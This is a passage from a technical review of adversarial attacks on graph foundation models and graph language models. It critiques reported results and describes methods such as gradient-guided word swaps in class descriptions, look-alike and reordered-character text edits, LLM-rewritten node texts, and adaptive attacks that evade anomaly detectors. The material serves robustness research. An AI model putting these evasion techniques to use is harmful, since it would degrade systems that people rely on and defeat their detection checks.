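The figure of 46.84% is also exactly R-GFM's mean accuracy on clean data over eight graphs with one label per class, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. In the companion test, which deletes edges, R-GFM starts at 52.67%. If it starts at the same accuracy in the masking test, masking half of the nodes lowers accuracy by about 5.8 points.

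R-GFM's lead of about five points in the masking test may have little to do with masking. On clean data with one label per class, its mean over the eight graphs is 5.5 points higher than G2PM's, the best baseline mean. If the masking test used similar graphs, R-GFM was already ahead by about as much before masking.

GFMate (Jiang, Qiu and Huang) changes only what happens after the encoder. It learns a shift for each class prototype and a weight for the prediction from each layer. It also learns from unlabelled test nodes by finding the class each node resembles least and pushing that class's prototype away from the node. Ruling out a wrong class is safer than guessing the right one. On Cora, with one label per class, GFMate correctly rules out a class for 96.6% of test nodes.

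Jiang and colleagues shuffled the features of test nodes and measured accuracy in percent, again with one label per class.

| Share shuffled | Texas | Cornell | CiteSeer | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 79.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 72.6 | 79.1 | 54.5 | 59.3 |
| 50% | 71.2 | 79.1 | 54.4 | 59.0 |

Texas and Cornell are small networks of university web pages. The loss on Cora is 0.7 points, well below the standard error of about 2.4 points for five runs. Either GFMate gets most of its information from the links, or the shuffling is milder than it sounds. The table includes no other model under the same shuffling, so it does not show whether GFMate is more robust than a GCN. GFMate also adapts to the shuffled nodes before it classifies them, which a model with fixed weights cannot do.

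### Better accuracy before any noise

The simplest explanation for the pretrained models' lead is that they are more accurate with few labels even when the features are clean. Shi and colleagues' tables contain no clean accuracies, so they can't be used to test this. Liu and colleagues report clean results for the GCN and MDGFM with five labels per class. The table shows MDGFM's lead over the GCN in each paper, in percentage points.

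| Graph | Clean, Liu and colleagues | Noise at λ = 0.8, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 22.4 | 17.0 |
| CiteSeer | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| PubMed | 10.0 | 12.9 |

On two of the three graphs, the lead is larger without noise than with it, so noise is not needed to produce a lead of this size. The difference between the two columns does not measure the effect of noise, because the papers use different pretraining graphs and training settings.

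Absolute accuracies differ too much between papers for a closer comparison. Shi and colleagues' GCN scores 45.9% on Cora at λ = 0.8, while Liu and colleagues' GCN scores 39.5% on clean data with the same number of labels. Liu and colleagues report 23.3% for MDGFM on clean CiteSeer with one label per class, while Jiang and colleagues report 42.2% for the same setting.

Weak baselines may also account for part of the lead. Kipf and Welling's GCN reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora with 20 labels per class, more than twice the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' GCN with five. On PubMed, the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' GCN falls from 44.3% to 38.8% as the labels increase from one per class to five, whereas a well-tuned model should not get worse with more labelled data.

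In an older test, Wu and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with 20 labels per class and added noise to all 2,708 papers. Interpolating between their results at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 gives about 50% at λ = 0.8. Shi and colleagues' five-label GCN did worse at λ = 0.8, with noise in only 35 papers. The two papers may define r differently, but the comparison also suggests that scarce labels hurt the five-label GCN at least as much as the noise did.

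Giving the GCN more labels would test this explanation on its own. A tester could add labelled nodes until the GCN's clean accuracy equals SA²GFM's, then apply the same noise to the same number of labelled nodes per class, leaving the extra ones clean. It would be better to also report the result with noise in every labelled node, because the clean extra nodes dilute the attack.

### Extra data and a better way to use the labels

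Pretrained models are also trained on graphs that the GCN doesn't use. Jiang and colleagues varied this source data by pretraining GFMate's encoder on one kind of graph at a time. With only biological graphs, it scored 55.1% on Cora, against 59.7% with all the source graphs. Both results are far above their GCN's 29.9%, so the choice and amount of source data explain only a small part of the gap.

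Pretraining on data from other domains can even reduce accuracy. Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of ProNoG, a graph prompting method, one pretrained on the target graph and the other on different graphs. The second version was less accurate on all eight graphs with results for both, by 6.6 points on average. On Cora, its accuracy was 40.1%, compared with 56.5% for the first.

How a model uses its few labels seems to matter more. Four of Jiang and colleagues' results on clean Cora with one label per class show this:

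| Model | Accuracy on Cora |
|---|---|
| GCN trained from scratch | 29.9% |
| Encoder pretrained on link prediction, then fine-tuned | 35.6% |
| GFMate without the unlabelled test nodes | 54.6% |
| GFMate with the unlabelled test nodes | 59.7% |

The largest gain, 19 points, comes with the switch from ordinary fine-tuning to adjusting prototypes and layer weights. The pretraining graphs also change at this step, from Cora itself to graphs from several domains, but the ProNoG result suggests that this change alone would not have helped. Learning from unlabelled test nodes adds another five points. Both gains would raise GFMate's accuracy under noise if they persisted there, even though neither comes from a defence against noise.

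Pretraining alone also did little to separate Cora's classes in SA²GFM's embeddings. Shi and colleagues measure the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones. The score is 0.03 before adaptation and 0.10 after it.

An experiment could isolate the effect of pretraining by running SA²GFM's adaptation procedure on a GCN encoder with random weights. With the same prototypes and prompts, this model would differ from the pretrained one only in its encoder weights.

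### Slower decline under noise

Shi and colleagues attribute SA²GFM's results to its structure prompts and bottleneck, which they believe preserve useful information and filter out noise. The model's design makes part of this explanation plausible. Half of the encoder's input comes from sentences that do not depend on the features. The encoder is also frozen, so noisy support examples cannot distort its weights, whereas a GCN trained from scratch fits all its weights to those examples.

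The ablation suggests that the components matter. Removing the structure prompts and the bottleneck together lowered accuracy the most. Removing the routing hurt mainly under targeted attacks, and removing the structure refinement hurt mainly when the edges were damaged. But the ablation includes no clean condition, so it cannot show whether the components make the model more resistant to noise or just more accurate in general. Structure prompts might, for example, raise accuracy by five points both on clean data and under noise. The ablation also cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the bottleneck, because it removes both at once.

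A pretrained model with no specific defence seems to achieve more than half of SA²GFM's lead over the GCN. At λ = 0.4, GraphBridge is 11.4 points ahead of the GCN on average, and SA²GFM is 19.4 points ahead. The remaining eight points are the most that SA²GFM's defences could have added relative to GraphBridge, and they include any difference in clean accuracy between the two models.

Testing directly whether SA²GFM declines more slowly requires each model's accuracy at λ = 0, on the same support sets as the noisy runs. Noise at λ = 0.4 can have several times the norm of a Cora paper's feature vector, so much of the damage may occur before this first measurement. If the GCN lost ten points between 0 and 0.4 and SA²GFM lost two, Shi and colleagues' reading would explain a large part of the gap. If both lost three points, roughly what they lose between 0.4 and 0.8, nearly all of SA²GFM's lead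 would already exist on clean data.

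## Pretrained and standard models under optimised attacks

The tests in which SA²GFM beat the GCN used random noise. The broadest evidence on how pretrained models handle adversarial perturbations comes from Kumar and Mishra (July 2026), who attacked six public graph foundation models after training: GraphAny, OpenGraph, AnyGraph, OFA, ZeroG and GFT. Only the attack on GraphAny changed the feature matrix X. The others changed edges, class descriptions or vectors inside the model.

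### Attacks on inputs and on representations

Kumar and Mishra divide each model into an alignment layer Φ, which maps graphs from every domain into one shared space, and a decoder g, which turns the result into predictions. The full model is g(Φ(A, X, text)). An alignment layer must apply the same map to all domains, receive every input before any task-specific step, and give the decoder a low-dimensional or discrete output. The hidden layers of a GCN trained on Cora do not qualify, because they serve only Cora. Kumar and Mishra are concerned that a flaw in the shared layer could affect every domain.

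An input attack changes something the model accepts from outside, such as features, edges or words, while a representation attack changes the vectors that Φ passes to g. The study reports the two separately because there may be no input that produces the altered vectors. On Cora, changing OpenGraph's internal vectors by 40–80% of their length cut its accuracy from 75% to 1%. An attack that could change a fifth of the graph's edges lowered accuracy by only 4% in relative terms.

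The table gives attack success, measured as the relative drop in accuracy. AnyGraph predicts links, so its figures are relative drops in Recall@20, the share of true links that appear in the model's top 20 suggestions.

| Model | Input attack changes | Graphs | Peak | Mean | Peak for representation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 9 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 5 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
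| OFA | Class descriptions | 2 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| AnyGraph | Edges | 6 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| OpenGraph | Edges | 3 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| GFT | Not tested | – | – | – | 0.71 |

Three of the six models lose at least half of their accuracy on some graph. By the mean, only GraphAny and OFA do.

### Feature changes against GraphAny

GraphAny lost most of its accuracy on the citation networks (attack success was 0.87 on Cora, 0.92 on Citeseer and 0.98 on PubMed) and on the Wikipedia network WikiCS (0.98). Attack success was lower on two Amazon product graphs (0.61 and 0.69) and on the small university web graphs Cornell (0.71), Wisconsin (0.64) and Texas (0.43).

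These are the best results over two kinds of budget. The dense attack could move every feature by up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and the sparse attack could change up to 5, 10, 25 or 50 entries per node. On Cora, the sparse attack with the smallest budget changed about four entries per node and had an attack success of 0.52. With a budget of 25, it matched the dense attack at 0.87. Random sparse changes scored only 0.02 to 0.05, so the damage came from the choice of entries.

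On most graphs, random changes with the same budget lowered accuracy by at most 3%. The exceptions were PubMed and WikiCS, which have the densest features and where Kumar and Mishra report that random noise also lowered accuracy "somewhat". The attack reached 0.98 on these two graphs, but they give no figure for random noise, so it is unclear how much of that damage required optimisation.

The dense budget is also hard to interpret because the study does not specify how the features were preprocessed. On Cora's raw 0/1 features, moving all 1,433 entries by 0.2 gives a change of Euclidean length 7.6, more than the 6 needed to replace every word in an 18-word paper. If the features were first divided by their row sums, 0.2 would be 3.6 times the weight of one word in the same paper. The study also does not specify how far a single entry could move in the sparse attack.

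The study also leaves open whether the attacker could alter the labelled nodes that GraphAny uses to compute its weights. If so, the attack would partly be poisoning.

The feature attack seems to work mainly through the linear models' class scores, which GraphAny recomputes for each graph, rather than through its shared component, a small attention module. In one of the study's checks, the part of the attack's effect that passed through the module's input distances changed only 17 of 1,000 nodes.

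### Edited class descriptions

The attack on OFA and ZeroG replaces words in the class descriptions as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the embedding of each token, a word or part of a word, in the description.
2. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement from the vocabulary.
3. Run the best candidates through the real sentence encoder and make the one replacement that raises the loss most.
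4. Repeat up to eight times per class, keeping the cosine similarity between the new and original descriptions at 0.70 or more.

ZeroG's accuracy fell by 32% on Cora, 69% on Citeseer and 57% on PubMed. OFA's fell by 54% on Cora and 63% on PubMed. The similarity limit does not guarantee that an edited description keeps its meaning for a reader.

ZeroG lost no accuracy on Reddit and Instagram, the two-class social networks, so either it was barely better than chance on them or the search missed an attack that works. Kumar and Mishra argue that the search did not fail, because even unconstrained changes to the class embeddings lowered accuracy by only 2% and 0.3%. But swapping the two class embeddings would reverse every prediction and turn an accuracy of a into 1 − a. If no change to the embeddings can lower accuracy by more than 2%, a can be at most 50.5%.

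The study replaced OFA's trained decoder with a simpler comparison of text embeddings, and it ran ZeroG without its fine-tuned adapter weights or its step for spreading predictions between neighbours. The percentages may therefore differ for the complete models.

### Edge attacks on OpenGraph and AnyGraph

OpenGraph's main result understates its vulnerability. In a supplementary test, Kumar and Mishra used an ordinary gradient attack to choose edge changes that would harm a plain GCN, then gave the altered graph to OpenGraph. With 20% of PubMed's edges changed, OpenGraph's accuracy fell by 63%, compared with 30% under the attack designed for it. This drop exceeds the study's threshold of one half, which makes OpenGraph the fourth broken model. On Cora, the attack designed for OpenGraph did less damage (0.04) than random edge changes (0.09).

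Attacking OpenGraph's edges through gradients is difficult because its input comes from an SVD of the adjacency matrix, and gradients through that step are unstable. Kumar and Mishra therefore derived a separate attack from the formula for how eigenvectors move. If the normalised adjacency matrix Ā has eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors q, a small change dĀ moves eigenvector k by

dq_k = Σ_{m≠k} [ q_mᵀ dĀ q_k / (λ_k − λ_m) ] q_m

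When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the denominator is tiny and a small edit can rotate the eigenvectors far. The eigenvalue gaps in OpenGraph's matrix are so small (median about 0.0004) that the formula becomes unreliable, and the attack has to limit the smallest denominators. The attack reached 0.15 with 10% of edges changed and 0.16 with 20%, compared with 0.03 and 0.09 for random changes.

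In principle, a feature attacker could exploit the same effect in any model that recomputes an SVD of X. AnyGraph uses such an SVD, but Kumar and Mishra describe its feature component as inert. Changing AnyGraph's features and edges together did no more damage than changing its edges alone.

### Comparison with standard networks

To test whether pretrained models are unusually fragile, Kumar and Mishra trained a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model on each of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, giving nine standard networks. GraphSAGE is a GNN that processes a node's own vector separately from its neighbours' vectors. Kumar and Mishra then attacked the vector that each network's last layer reads and did the same to the foundation models' internal representations.

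The threshold in the table is the size of the change at which a model loses half of its accuracy. It is given as a fraction of the representation's average length.

| Model | Representation changed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT | Node embedding before the last layer | 0.48–0.70 (mean 0.61) |
| GraphAny | Class scores from its linear models | 0.62 |
| AnyGraph | SVD-based vector | 0.56 |
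| GFT | Embedding before the codebook | 0.55 |
| OFA, ZeroG | Sentence embedding | 0.14 |
| OpenGraph | SVD-based vector | 0.12 |

GraphAny, AnyGraph and GFT fall in the same range as the standard networks. An attack on OpenGraph needs only a fifth of the change needed for the average standard network, and Kumar and Mishra treat OpenGraph as the only case of a fragile alignment layer.

As a check, two simple classifiers were trained on OpenGraph's internal vectors for Cora. The linear classifier collapsed at 0.04 and the two-layer network at 0.09, while OpenGraph's own transformer decoder lasted until 0.15. The weakness therefore lies in the vectors, which are long but leave small margins between classes. The transformer may look more robust than it is, because it samples some of its reference points at random, which makes it harder to attack.

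A linear classifier on OFA's sentence embeddings also collapsed early, at 0.13. Kumar and Mishra attribute the weakness to the sentence embeddings rather than the alignment layer. But they define the alignment layer in OFA and ZeroG as the text embedding space. By that definition, their comparison shows that three models have unusually fragile alignment layers.

The comparison also covers only internal representations. An attacker who edits features might easily move one model's representation by 60% of its length but be unable to move another's by 12%.

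The study does not test standard and pretrained models under the same feature budget, and its supplement compares attacks only on OpenGraph's edges. Projected gradient ascent on node features also works on a GCN, so running it within GraphAny's budgets would have provided the comparison, although the supplement states that feature attacks have no classical counterpart to use as a baseline.

Results from Mafi and colleagues suggest that a GCN could do just as badly. Their feature attack cut a GCN's accuracy on PubMed from 86.1% to about 22%, a relative drop of 0.74. The attack's budget allowed each node's features to change by a length of about 0.07 on average. The dense attack on GraphAny could change each PubMed node's features by a length of 1.1 at its smallest limit and 4.5 at its largest. If the features were on the same scale, the GCN lost three-quarters of its accuracy to changes at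 least 15 times smaller than those allowed against GraphAny. GraphAny's 0.98 is therefore no evidence that pretrained models are easier to attack than standard ones.

### How directly the decoder reads the representation

Kumar and Mishra propose that a model loses more accuracy under attack when its decoder reads the representation directly. GraphAny takes a weighted average of class scores, so a change in those scores affects the prediction almost directly. OpenGraph's transformer may be insensitive to many of the directions in which an edge attack moves its input.

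The carrier gain κ measures how far an attack moves a node's representation towards the decision boundary per unit of budget. Estimating κ from the initial slope of the curve of attack success against budget gives 7.1 for GraphAny, 5.9 for ZeroG, 5.2 for OFA, 2.5 for AnyGraph and 0.3 for OpenGraph.

Across 21 combinations of model and graph under realistic attacks, κ correlates with attack success at 0.72. This is weak support, because both numbers come from the same curve, and a curve that starts steeply will usually end high. The models' budgets are also in different units, with one measured as a share of edges and another as a change in feature values.

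A better test predicts the collapse threshold without running an attack:

predicted threshold = m / (L · ‖S‖)

Here m is the node's margin, L is the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a small change near the clean representation, and ‖S‖ is the representation's length. For example, a margin of 2, an L of 1 and a length of 20 give a threshold of 0.1.

The predicted and measured thresholds have a rank correlation of 0.65 over 11 cases. Nine of these are the standard networks, and the other two are GraphAny and OpenGraph. Without OpenGraph, the correlation falls to 0.53, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Kumar and Mishra therefore call the formula a heuristic.

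Even a perfect correlation would explain only how models respond to changes in their representations. It would not explain why input attacks hurt GraphAny more than OpenGraph. That difference could also arise because one attack edits features and the other edits edges. Separating the two explanations would require applying the same kind of edit to models with different decoders.

The measured sensitivities fit part of the proposal. OpenGraph's transformer has an L of 0.81, compared with 1.5 to 5.7 for the standard networks, so it magnifies changes less. OpenGraph still has the lowest threshold because its vectors are long and its margins are small.

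### Defences and adaptive attacks

The study tested several defences, first against an attacker unaware of them and then against an adaptive one. Standardisation rescales the representation to a fixed mean and spread. Smoothing refers to randomised smoothing with noise added to the representation. The table gives attack success, so lower is better.

| Model and defence | No defence | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
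|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny, standardisation | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| GraphAny, smoothing (noise 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| GFT, standardisation | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GFT, smoothing (noise 0.25) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GFT, smoothing (noise 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GFT, less reliance on tokens | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

Standardisation protects GraphAny very well only when the attacker leaves it out of the gradient calculation. Including it restores the full effect of the attack. Standardisation also lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point. An adaptive attacker who averages the gradient over 32 draws of noise restores more than half of the damage that smoothing had prevented.

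Smoothing backfires on GFT because the added noise pushes more embeddings across the boundaries between codebook tokens. To confirm that token changes caused the errors in the original attack, Kumar and Mishra restored the clean tokens but kept the perturbation, and accuracy recovered.

The last row of the table makes that defence look worse than it is. GFT also classifies nodes by comparing their embeddings with class prototypes, and the adaptive attack targets this second method. The same attack on the undefended model scored 0.77, so relying less on tokens neither helped nor hurt. The undefended figure of 0.49 therefore came from an attack much weaker than the strongest available at that budget.

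Applied to OpenGraph, the edge defence GCN-SVD lowered attack success on Citeseer from 0.15 to 0.06, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 61% to 42%. On PubMed, it raised attack success from 0.17 to 0.36.

None of these tests used the feature attack that reached 0.98. The GraphAny rows come from a weaker attack on the distances that its attention module takes as input, and that attack had a success of 0.38 before any defence was applied. No defence has been tested on GraphAny against changes to X.

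### Detecting attacked inputs

A detector only has to flag an altered node, not classify it correctly. Kumar and Mishra fitted a distribution to clean representations and measured each new representation's Mahalanobis distance from the centre, which accounts for the normal spread in each direction. They chose a distance threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean nodes, which would be about 135 of Cora's 2,708 papers.

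At this setting, the test caught every attacked node on GraphAny and GFT but only 8% on ZeroG. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks an attacked node as more unusual than a clean one, was 1.00 for GraphAny and GFT and 0.66 for ZeroG. On OpenGraph and AnyGraph, the best detectors reached AUCs of only 0.72 and 0.67, even when the attack had destroyed the model's accuracy. Attacks on ZeroG, OpenGraph and AnyGraph are probably harder to detect because these models' clean representations vary in many directions, so an attack can cause errors while keeping representations within the normal range. The study measured an effective dimension of 73 for ZeroG's representation, five for GraphAny's and three for GFT's.

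An adaptive attacker can make its attack harder to detect by penalising unusual representations, though this can also make the attack less damaging. On GraphAny, the penalty lowered the detection AUC to 0.54, close to random guessing, but also cut attack success from 0.37 to 0.12. On GFT, a light penalty lowered the detection AUC to 0.87 and left attack success at 0.58.

Kumar and Mishra conclude that no strong attack escapes detection, but a test with an AUC of 0.87 is far from reliable. If the scores of clean and attacked nodes followed normal distributions with equal spread, the test would catch only about 48% of attacked nodes at a 5% false positive rate. The detection results for GraphAny also come from attacks on its internal representation, so they do not show whether the test would catch the feature attack.

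### Using one perturbation on several graphs

If every domain is mapped into the same space, a perturbation found on one graph might also work on another. Kumar and Mishra tested this with a single vector in a text embedding space, which they optimised on Cora and applied unchanged to Citeseer and PubMed. They tried one version that could point anywhere in the space and another that had to stay within the 16 main directions of the shared representation.

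| Length of vector | Permitted directions | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | All | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 1.34 | 16 shared | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 2.68 | All | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 2.68 | 16 shared | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The unrestricted vector does more damage than the restricted one on Cora. On PubMed, it does no more damage than a random vector, while the restricted one keeps some of its effect. Citeseer adds little to the comparison because the model's clean accuracy there was only 27%.

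An attack success of 0.22 is modest, and PubMed is another citation network. In other tests, a vector made on Cora lowered ZeroG's accuracy by 72% on Citeseer but by only 1% on PubMed. On Reddit it did no more damage than a random vector. These results suggest that some perturbations transfer between related graphs, but they do not support the study's broader claim that a single displacement degrades performance in every domain.

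Edge changes designed to attack either OpenGraph or AnyGraph transferred weakly to the other model. With 20% of the edges changed, attack success on the other model was between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.00 to 0.08 for random changes.

Attacks can also work without gradients. A search that used only ZeroG's output scores, with 237 to 343 queries per node, did 73–83% as much damage as the gradient attack. But the search still changed node embeddings inside the model, so this result does not show that an attacker who can edit only a node's text could do the same.

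### Independent tests

The closest independent test, though not a replication, is *ZeroGAR* (September 2026), a benchmark in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked 13 models that classify nodes on unseen graphs without labels, including ZeroG and OFA. They designed the attacks on a GCN and transferred them to the other models. Averaged over six graphs and three attack budgets, ZeroG's accuracy fell by 40% when they changed edges, 42% when they added nodes and 8% when they rewrote the text of existing nodes.

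Changing up to ten edges per target node cut ZeroG's accuracy on Instagram from 56.5% to 20.1%, although edits to class descriptions had no effect there. The edge attack targets one node at a time, so these figures are not directly comparable with results from attacks that use a single altered graph for all nodes.

OFA's average drops were smaller, at 2% for edges, 13% for added nodes and 8% for text. However, its accuracy had little room to fall, since it was only 26% on clean Cora and less than 1% on a graph of children's books with 24 classes. Zhang and colleagues did not attack numerical features. They also used the GCN only to design attacks, so the benchmark does not compare pretrained models with standard ones.

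In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GFT and OFA alongside a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE, but only with random feature noise. At the highest noise level, OFA lost 12.0 percentage points of accuracy, while the GAT lost 1.3.

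## Models whose node features come from text

Many graph models, including OFA and ZeroG, compute their node features from the text of abstracts, product descriptions or user profiles. An attacker can rewrite that text but cannot directly set the entries of the feature matrix X.

### From text to features

Many newer pipelines use a text encoder, such as the pretrained language model RoBERTa, instead of word lists like Cora's. The encoder turns the text s_v of node v into a dense vector E(s_v), and its weights often stay fixed while the GNN trains. Some methods first have a large language model write an explanation of the text, then encode the explanation together with the original.

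Other models give a large language model a prompt containing the texts of a node and some of its neighbours, and it outputs a class name. These models have no feature matrix. One of them, SFT-neighbor, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. It includes up to six neighbours in the prompt, choosing those with the most links, and truncates long texts to 128 tokens. Edits beyond that limit have no effect, but edits to a well-connected node's text can enter the prompts of many other nodes.

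When a model uses an encoder, the attacker's budget is a set of texts, and the permitted feature matrices are whatever those texts produce:

B(X) = { E(s′) : edits(s_v, s′_v) ≤ k and sim(s_v, s′_v) ≥ τ for every node v }

Here s′ is the collection of edited texts, "edits" counts changed words or characters, and "sim" measures how close an edited text stays to the original. The permitted edits produce a scattered set of points rather than a ball around X. Suppose a node has the vector (0.8, 0.3) and its margin is the first entry minus the second, or 0.5. An attacker who could move the vector by 0.4 in any direction could reduce the margin to −0.07. If the only permitted synonyms move the vector by (−0.1, 0.1), (0.3, −0.2) or (−0.2, −0.3), the most damaging one leaves a margin of 0.3 and the prediction holds. The attacker can use gradients to find promising words, but still has to run each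 candidate through the encoder, as Kumar and Mishra did for class descriptions.

The effect of a budget also depends on whether it counts characters or words. For a 150-word abstract of roughly 1,000 characters, a 10% budget allows 100 changes if it counts characters but 15 if it counts words. If the features are word counts, one wrong character is enough to stop a word from matching the dictionary, so the character budget could remove 100 words, although it is a poor way to add new ones.

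### Rewriting whole texts

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, compared four ordinary GNNs, 13 robust GNNs and three graph language models on ten datasets. Their main text attack is non-targeted and changes only the texts. It prompts GPT-4o-mini with a node's text, its label and its neighbours' labels to write a text of similar length that belongs to none of those classes. The evasion version rewrites the texts of 40% of the test nodes, favouring those with few neighbours, and the poisoning version rewrites the texts of 80% of the training nodes.

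This attack has no similarity limit. It uses the labels but not the victim model, so it is neither random feature noise nor an optimised perturbation. The old label may no longer apply, as when every word of a Cora paper is replaced. Only the node's neighbours still indicate the original class, so the test largely measures how much a model relies on them.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and WikiCS. The edge attack changes 20% of the edges after training. GNNGuard defends against edge attacks by filtering out messages between nodes with dissimilar features. LLaGA uses a projector, a small trained network, to convert node embeddings into input for a language model.

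| Model | Clean | Edges changed | Texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.2 | 62.6 | 73.4 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 82.7 | 50.9 |
| LLaGA | 84.3 | 74.0 | 69.6 |
| SFT-neighbor | 86.8 | 83.7 | 60.8 |
| SFT-auto | 84.7 | 83.3 | 74.5 |

Lei and colleagues call this pattern a trade-off between text and structure. A GCN relies on a node's neighbours, so it withstands perturbed texts better than perturbed edges. SFT-neighbor relies on the node's own text and shows the reverse. The balance also depends on the dataset. Using neighbours raises the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 77.2% to 89.7% on Computer, a graph of Amazon products, but only from 95.0% to 95.1% on PubMed, where a model can therefore ignore perturbed edges while losing little accuracy.

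Results for GNNGuard confirm that an edge defence can make a feature attack worse, because it cuts rewritten nodes off from their neighbours, the only remaining evidence of their class. On Cora, accuracy falls from 83.6% to 51.9%, about what one would expect if the model misclassified every rewritten node and did as well as before on the other 60%.

Defences against small feature changes did not help either. GCORN, which limits how far a model's output can move, was less accurate than a plain GCN under this attack on all eight datasets tested. NoisyGCN, which adds random feature noise during training, did about as well as the GCN. Replacing a whole text moves its vector much further than either method is designed to handle.

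Poisoning hurt the language models most. On CiteSeer, rewriting 80% of the training texts cut SFT-neighbor's accuracy from 72.0% to 46.4%, while a GCN's fell only from 74.0% to 68.7%. GNNGuard's accuracy fell to the same 17.98% on this graph with each of three text encoders, which suggests that it was predicting a single class for every node.

### How SFT-auto detects rewritten texts

Lei and colleagues first tried training the language model on corrupted data. When they replaced some of the training texts with texts from other classes, SFT-neighbor's average accuracy rose from 60.8% to 68.0% under the text attack but fell from 83.7% to 79.1% under the edge attack. Their defence, SFT-auto, instead tries to work out which input the attacker has changed:

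1. During training, the language model sees normal examples, examples with a text from the wrong class and the label "text_attacked", and examples with no text of their own.
2. At test time, the model assigns each node either a class or the label "text_attacked".
3. If it flags a node's text, it discards that text and classifies the node from its neighbours.
4. If at least half of a node's neighbours have a cosine similarity to it below 0.5, the method treats the edges as suspect. It then uses the node's own text and only the similar neighbours.

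SFT-auto comes close to the best result in both attack columns of the table. Its accuracy under the text attack is only about one point above a plain GCN's, so the main achievement is combining that with resistance to edge changes. It also lowers clean accuracy by about two points compared with SFT-neighbor, and by five on Cora. (The four accuracies behind its average under edge changes also appear in another of the paper's tables under SFT-neighbor's name, so one of the two rows is mislabelled.)

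The detector suits this attack very well because the model is prompted to flag a node whose class differs from that of most of its neighbours, and the attacker prompts for text that gives the node such a class. An adaptive attacker could instead choose a wrong class that some of the neighbours share. The paper's adaptive attacks target GNNGuard and the choice of text encoder, not this detector.

### Look-alike and reordered characters

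*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks whose edits a human reader would not notice. One replaces letters with look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "о" for a Latin "o". The other stores characters in the wrong order and adds invisible control characters so that they display correctly. Both attacks are non-targeted and change only the texts, by up to 10% of the average text length.

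The attacker searches for edits that most change a machine translation of the text into French, on the assumption that these edits will also mislead a graph model. The attacker optimises the perturbation against the translation model, without using the graph, the labels or the victim model.

The victims were LLaGA and GraphPrompter, which passes the output of a GNN to a language model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

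| Dataset and model | Clean | Look-alikes in training | Reordering in training | Look-alikes at test time | Reordering at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, LLaGA | 71 | 54 | 46 | 32 | 20 |
| CiteSeer, GraphPrompter | 70 | 65 | 39 | 52 | 27 |
| PubMed, LLaGA | 90 | 72 | 67 | 36 | 28 |
| PubMed, GraphPrompter | 90 | 83 | 80 | 55 | 42 |

LLaGA's 28% accuracy on PubMed is below the 33% that uniform guessing would give, possibly because a language model can write an answer that names no class, which counts as an error. The attacks weakened steadily as the share of changed characters fell from 10% to 1%, and the gap between training-time and test-time attacks narrowed.

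Changing 10% of the edges at test time did less harm, leaving LLaGA at 50% on CiteSeer and 73% on PubMed. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that these models depend more on text than on structure, and contrast them with ordinary GNNs, where they consider feature attacks ineffective. But changing 10% of the characters is not equivalent to changing 10% of the edges, and they did not test an ordinary GNN under the same text edits. Mafi and colleagues also harmed a GCN's performance by changing only its features, which contradicts the claim that feature attacks are ineffective against GNNs.

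Their defence, GaLGuard, uses GPT-4 Turbo to repair each text and then removes edges between dissimilar nodes. The reported results are for Metattack, which changes only edges, so they do not show whether the repair step works against the text attacks. A simpler first step would be to flag any English abstract that contains direction-control characters, which English text does not ordinarily need.

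*TrustGLM* (2025), an earlier benchmark, attacks the prompts, texts and edges of graph language models. According to Lei and colleagues, it includes no ordinary or robust GNNs, so it cannot be used to compare graph language models with GNNs either.

### Eight ways of encoding text under poisoning

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, conclude that GNNs with language-model features are more robust than those with older features such as word counts. They tested all 24 combinations of eight text enhancers based on language models and three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). Two enhancers encode explanations or key phrases written by GPT-3.5, three use embeddings from large language models, and three use smaller language models.

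The text attacks are non-targeted and leave the graph unchanged. They edit the texts of the training nodes, which make up 10% of each graph, by introducing typos (DeepWordBug), substituting words (BERT-Attack) or paraphrasing sentences (MAYA). All three aim to preserve the meaning. MAYA did the most damage overall, but the largest relative drop with the older features was 7.9%, compared with 15.5% when Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

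Ma, Wang and Yan take this as evidence that text attacks are much weaker than edge attacks. The comparison favours edge attacks, because the text attacks they ran changed only 10% of the texts, none of them from test nodes, whereas Metattack could alter edges anywhere in the graph. Lei and colleagues found much larger losses when they rewrote the texts of test nodes.

### Does a stronger encoder make a GNN more robust?

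The claim holds for accuracy under attack in the poisoning experiments, but most of the advantage already exists on clean data. The next table shows the eight enhancers' average lead over the older features, in percentage points, with a GCN. The clean figures are calculated from the accuracies and relative drops that Ma, Wang and Yan report.

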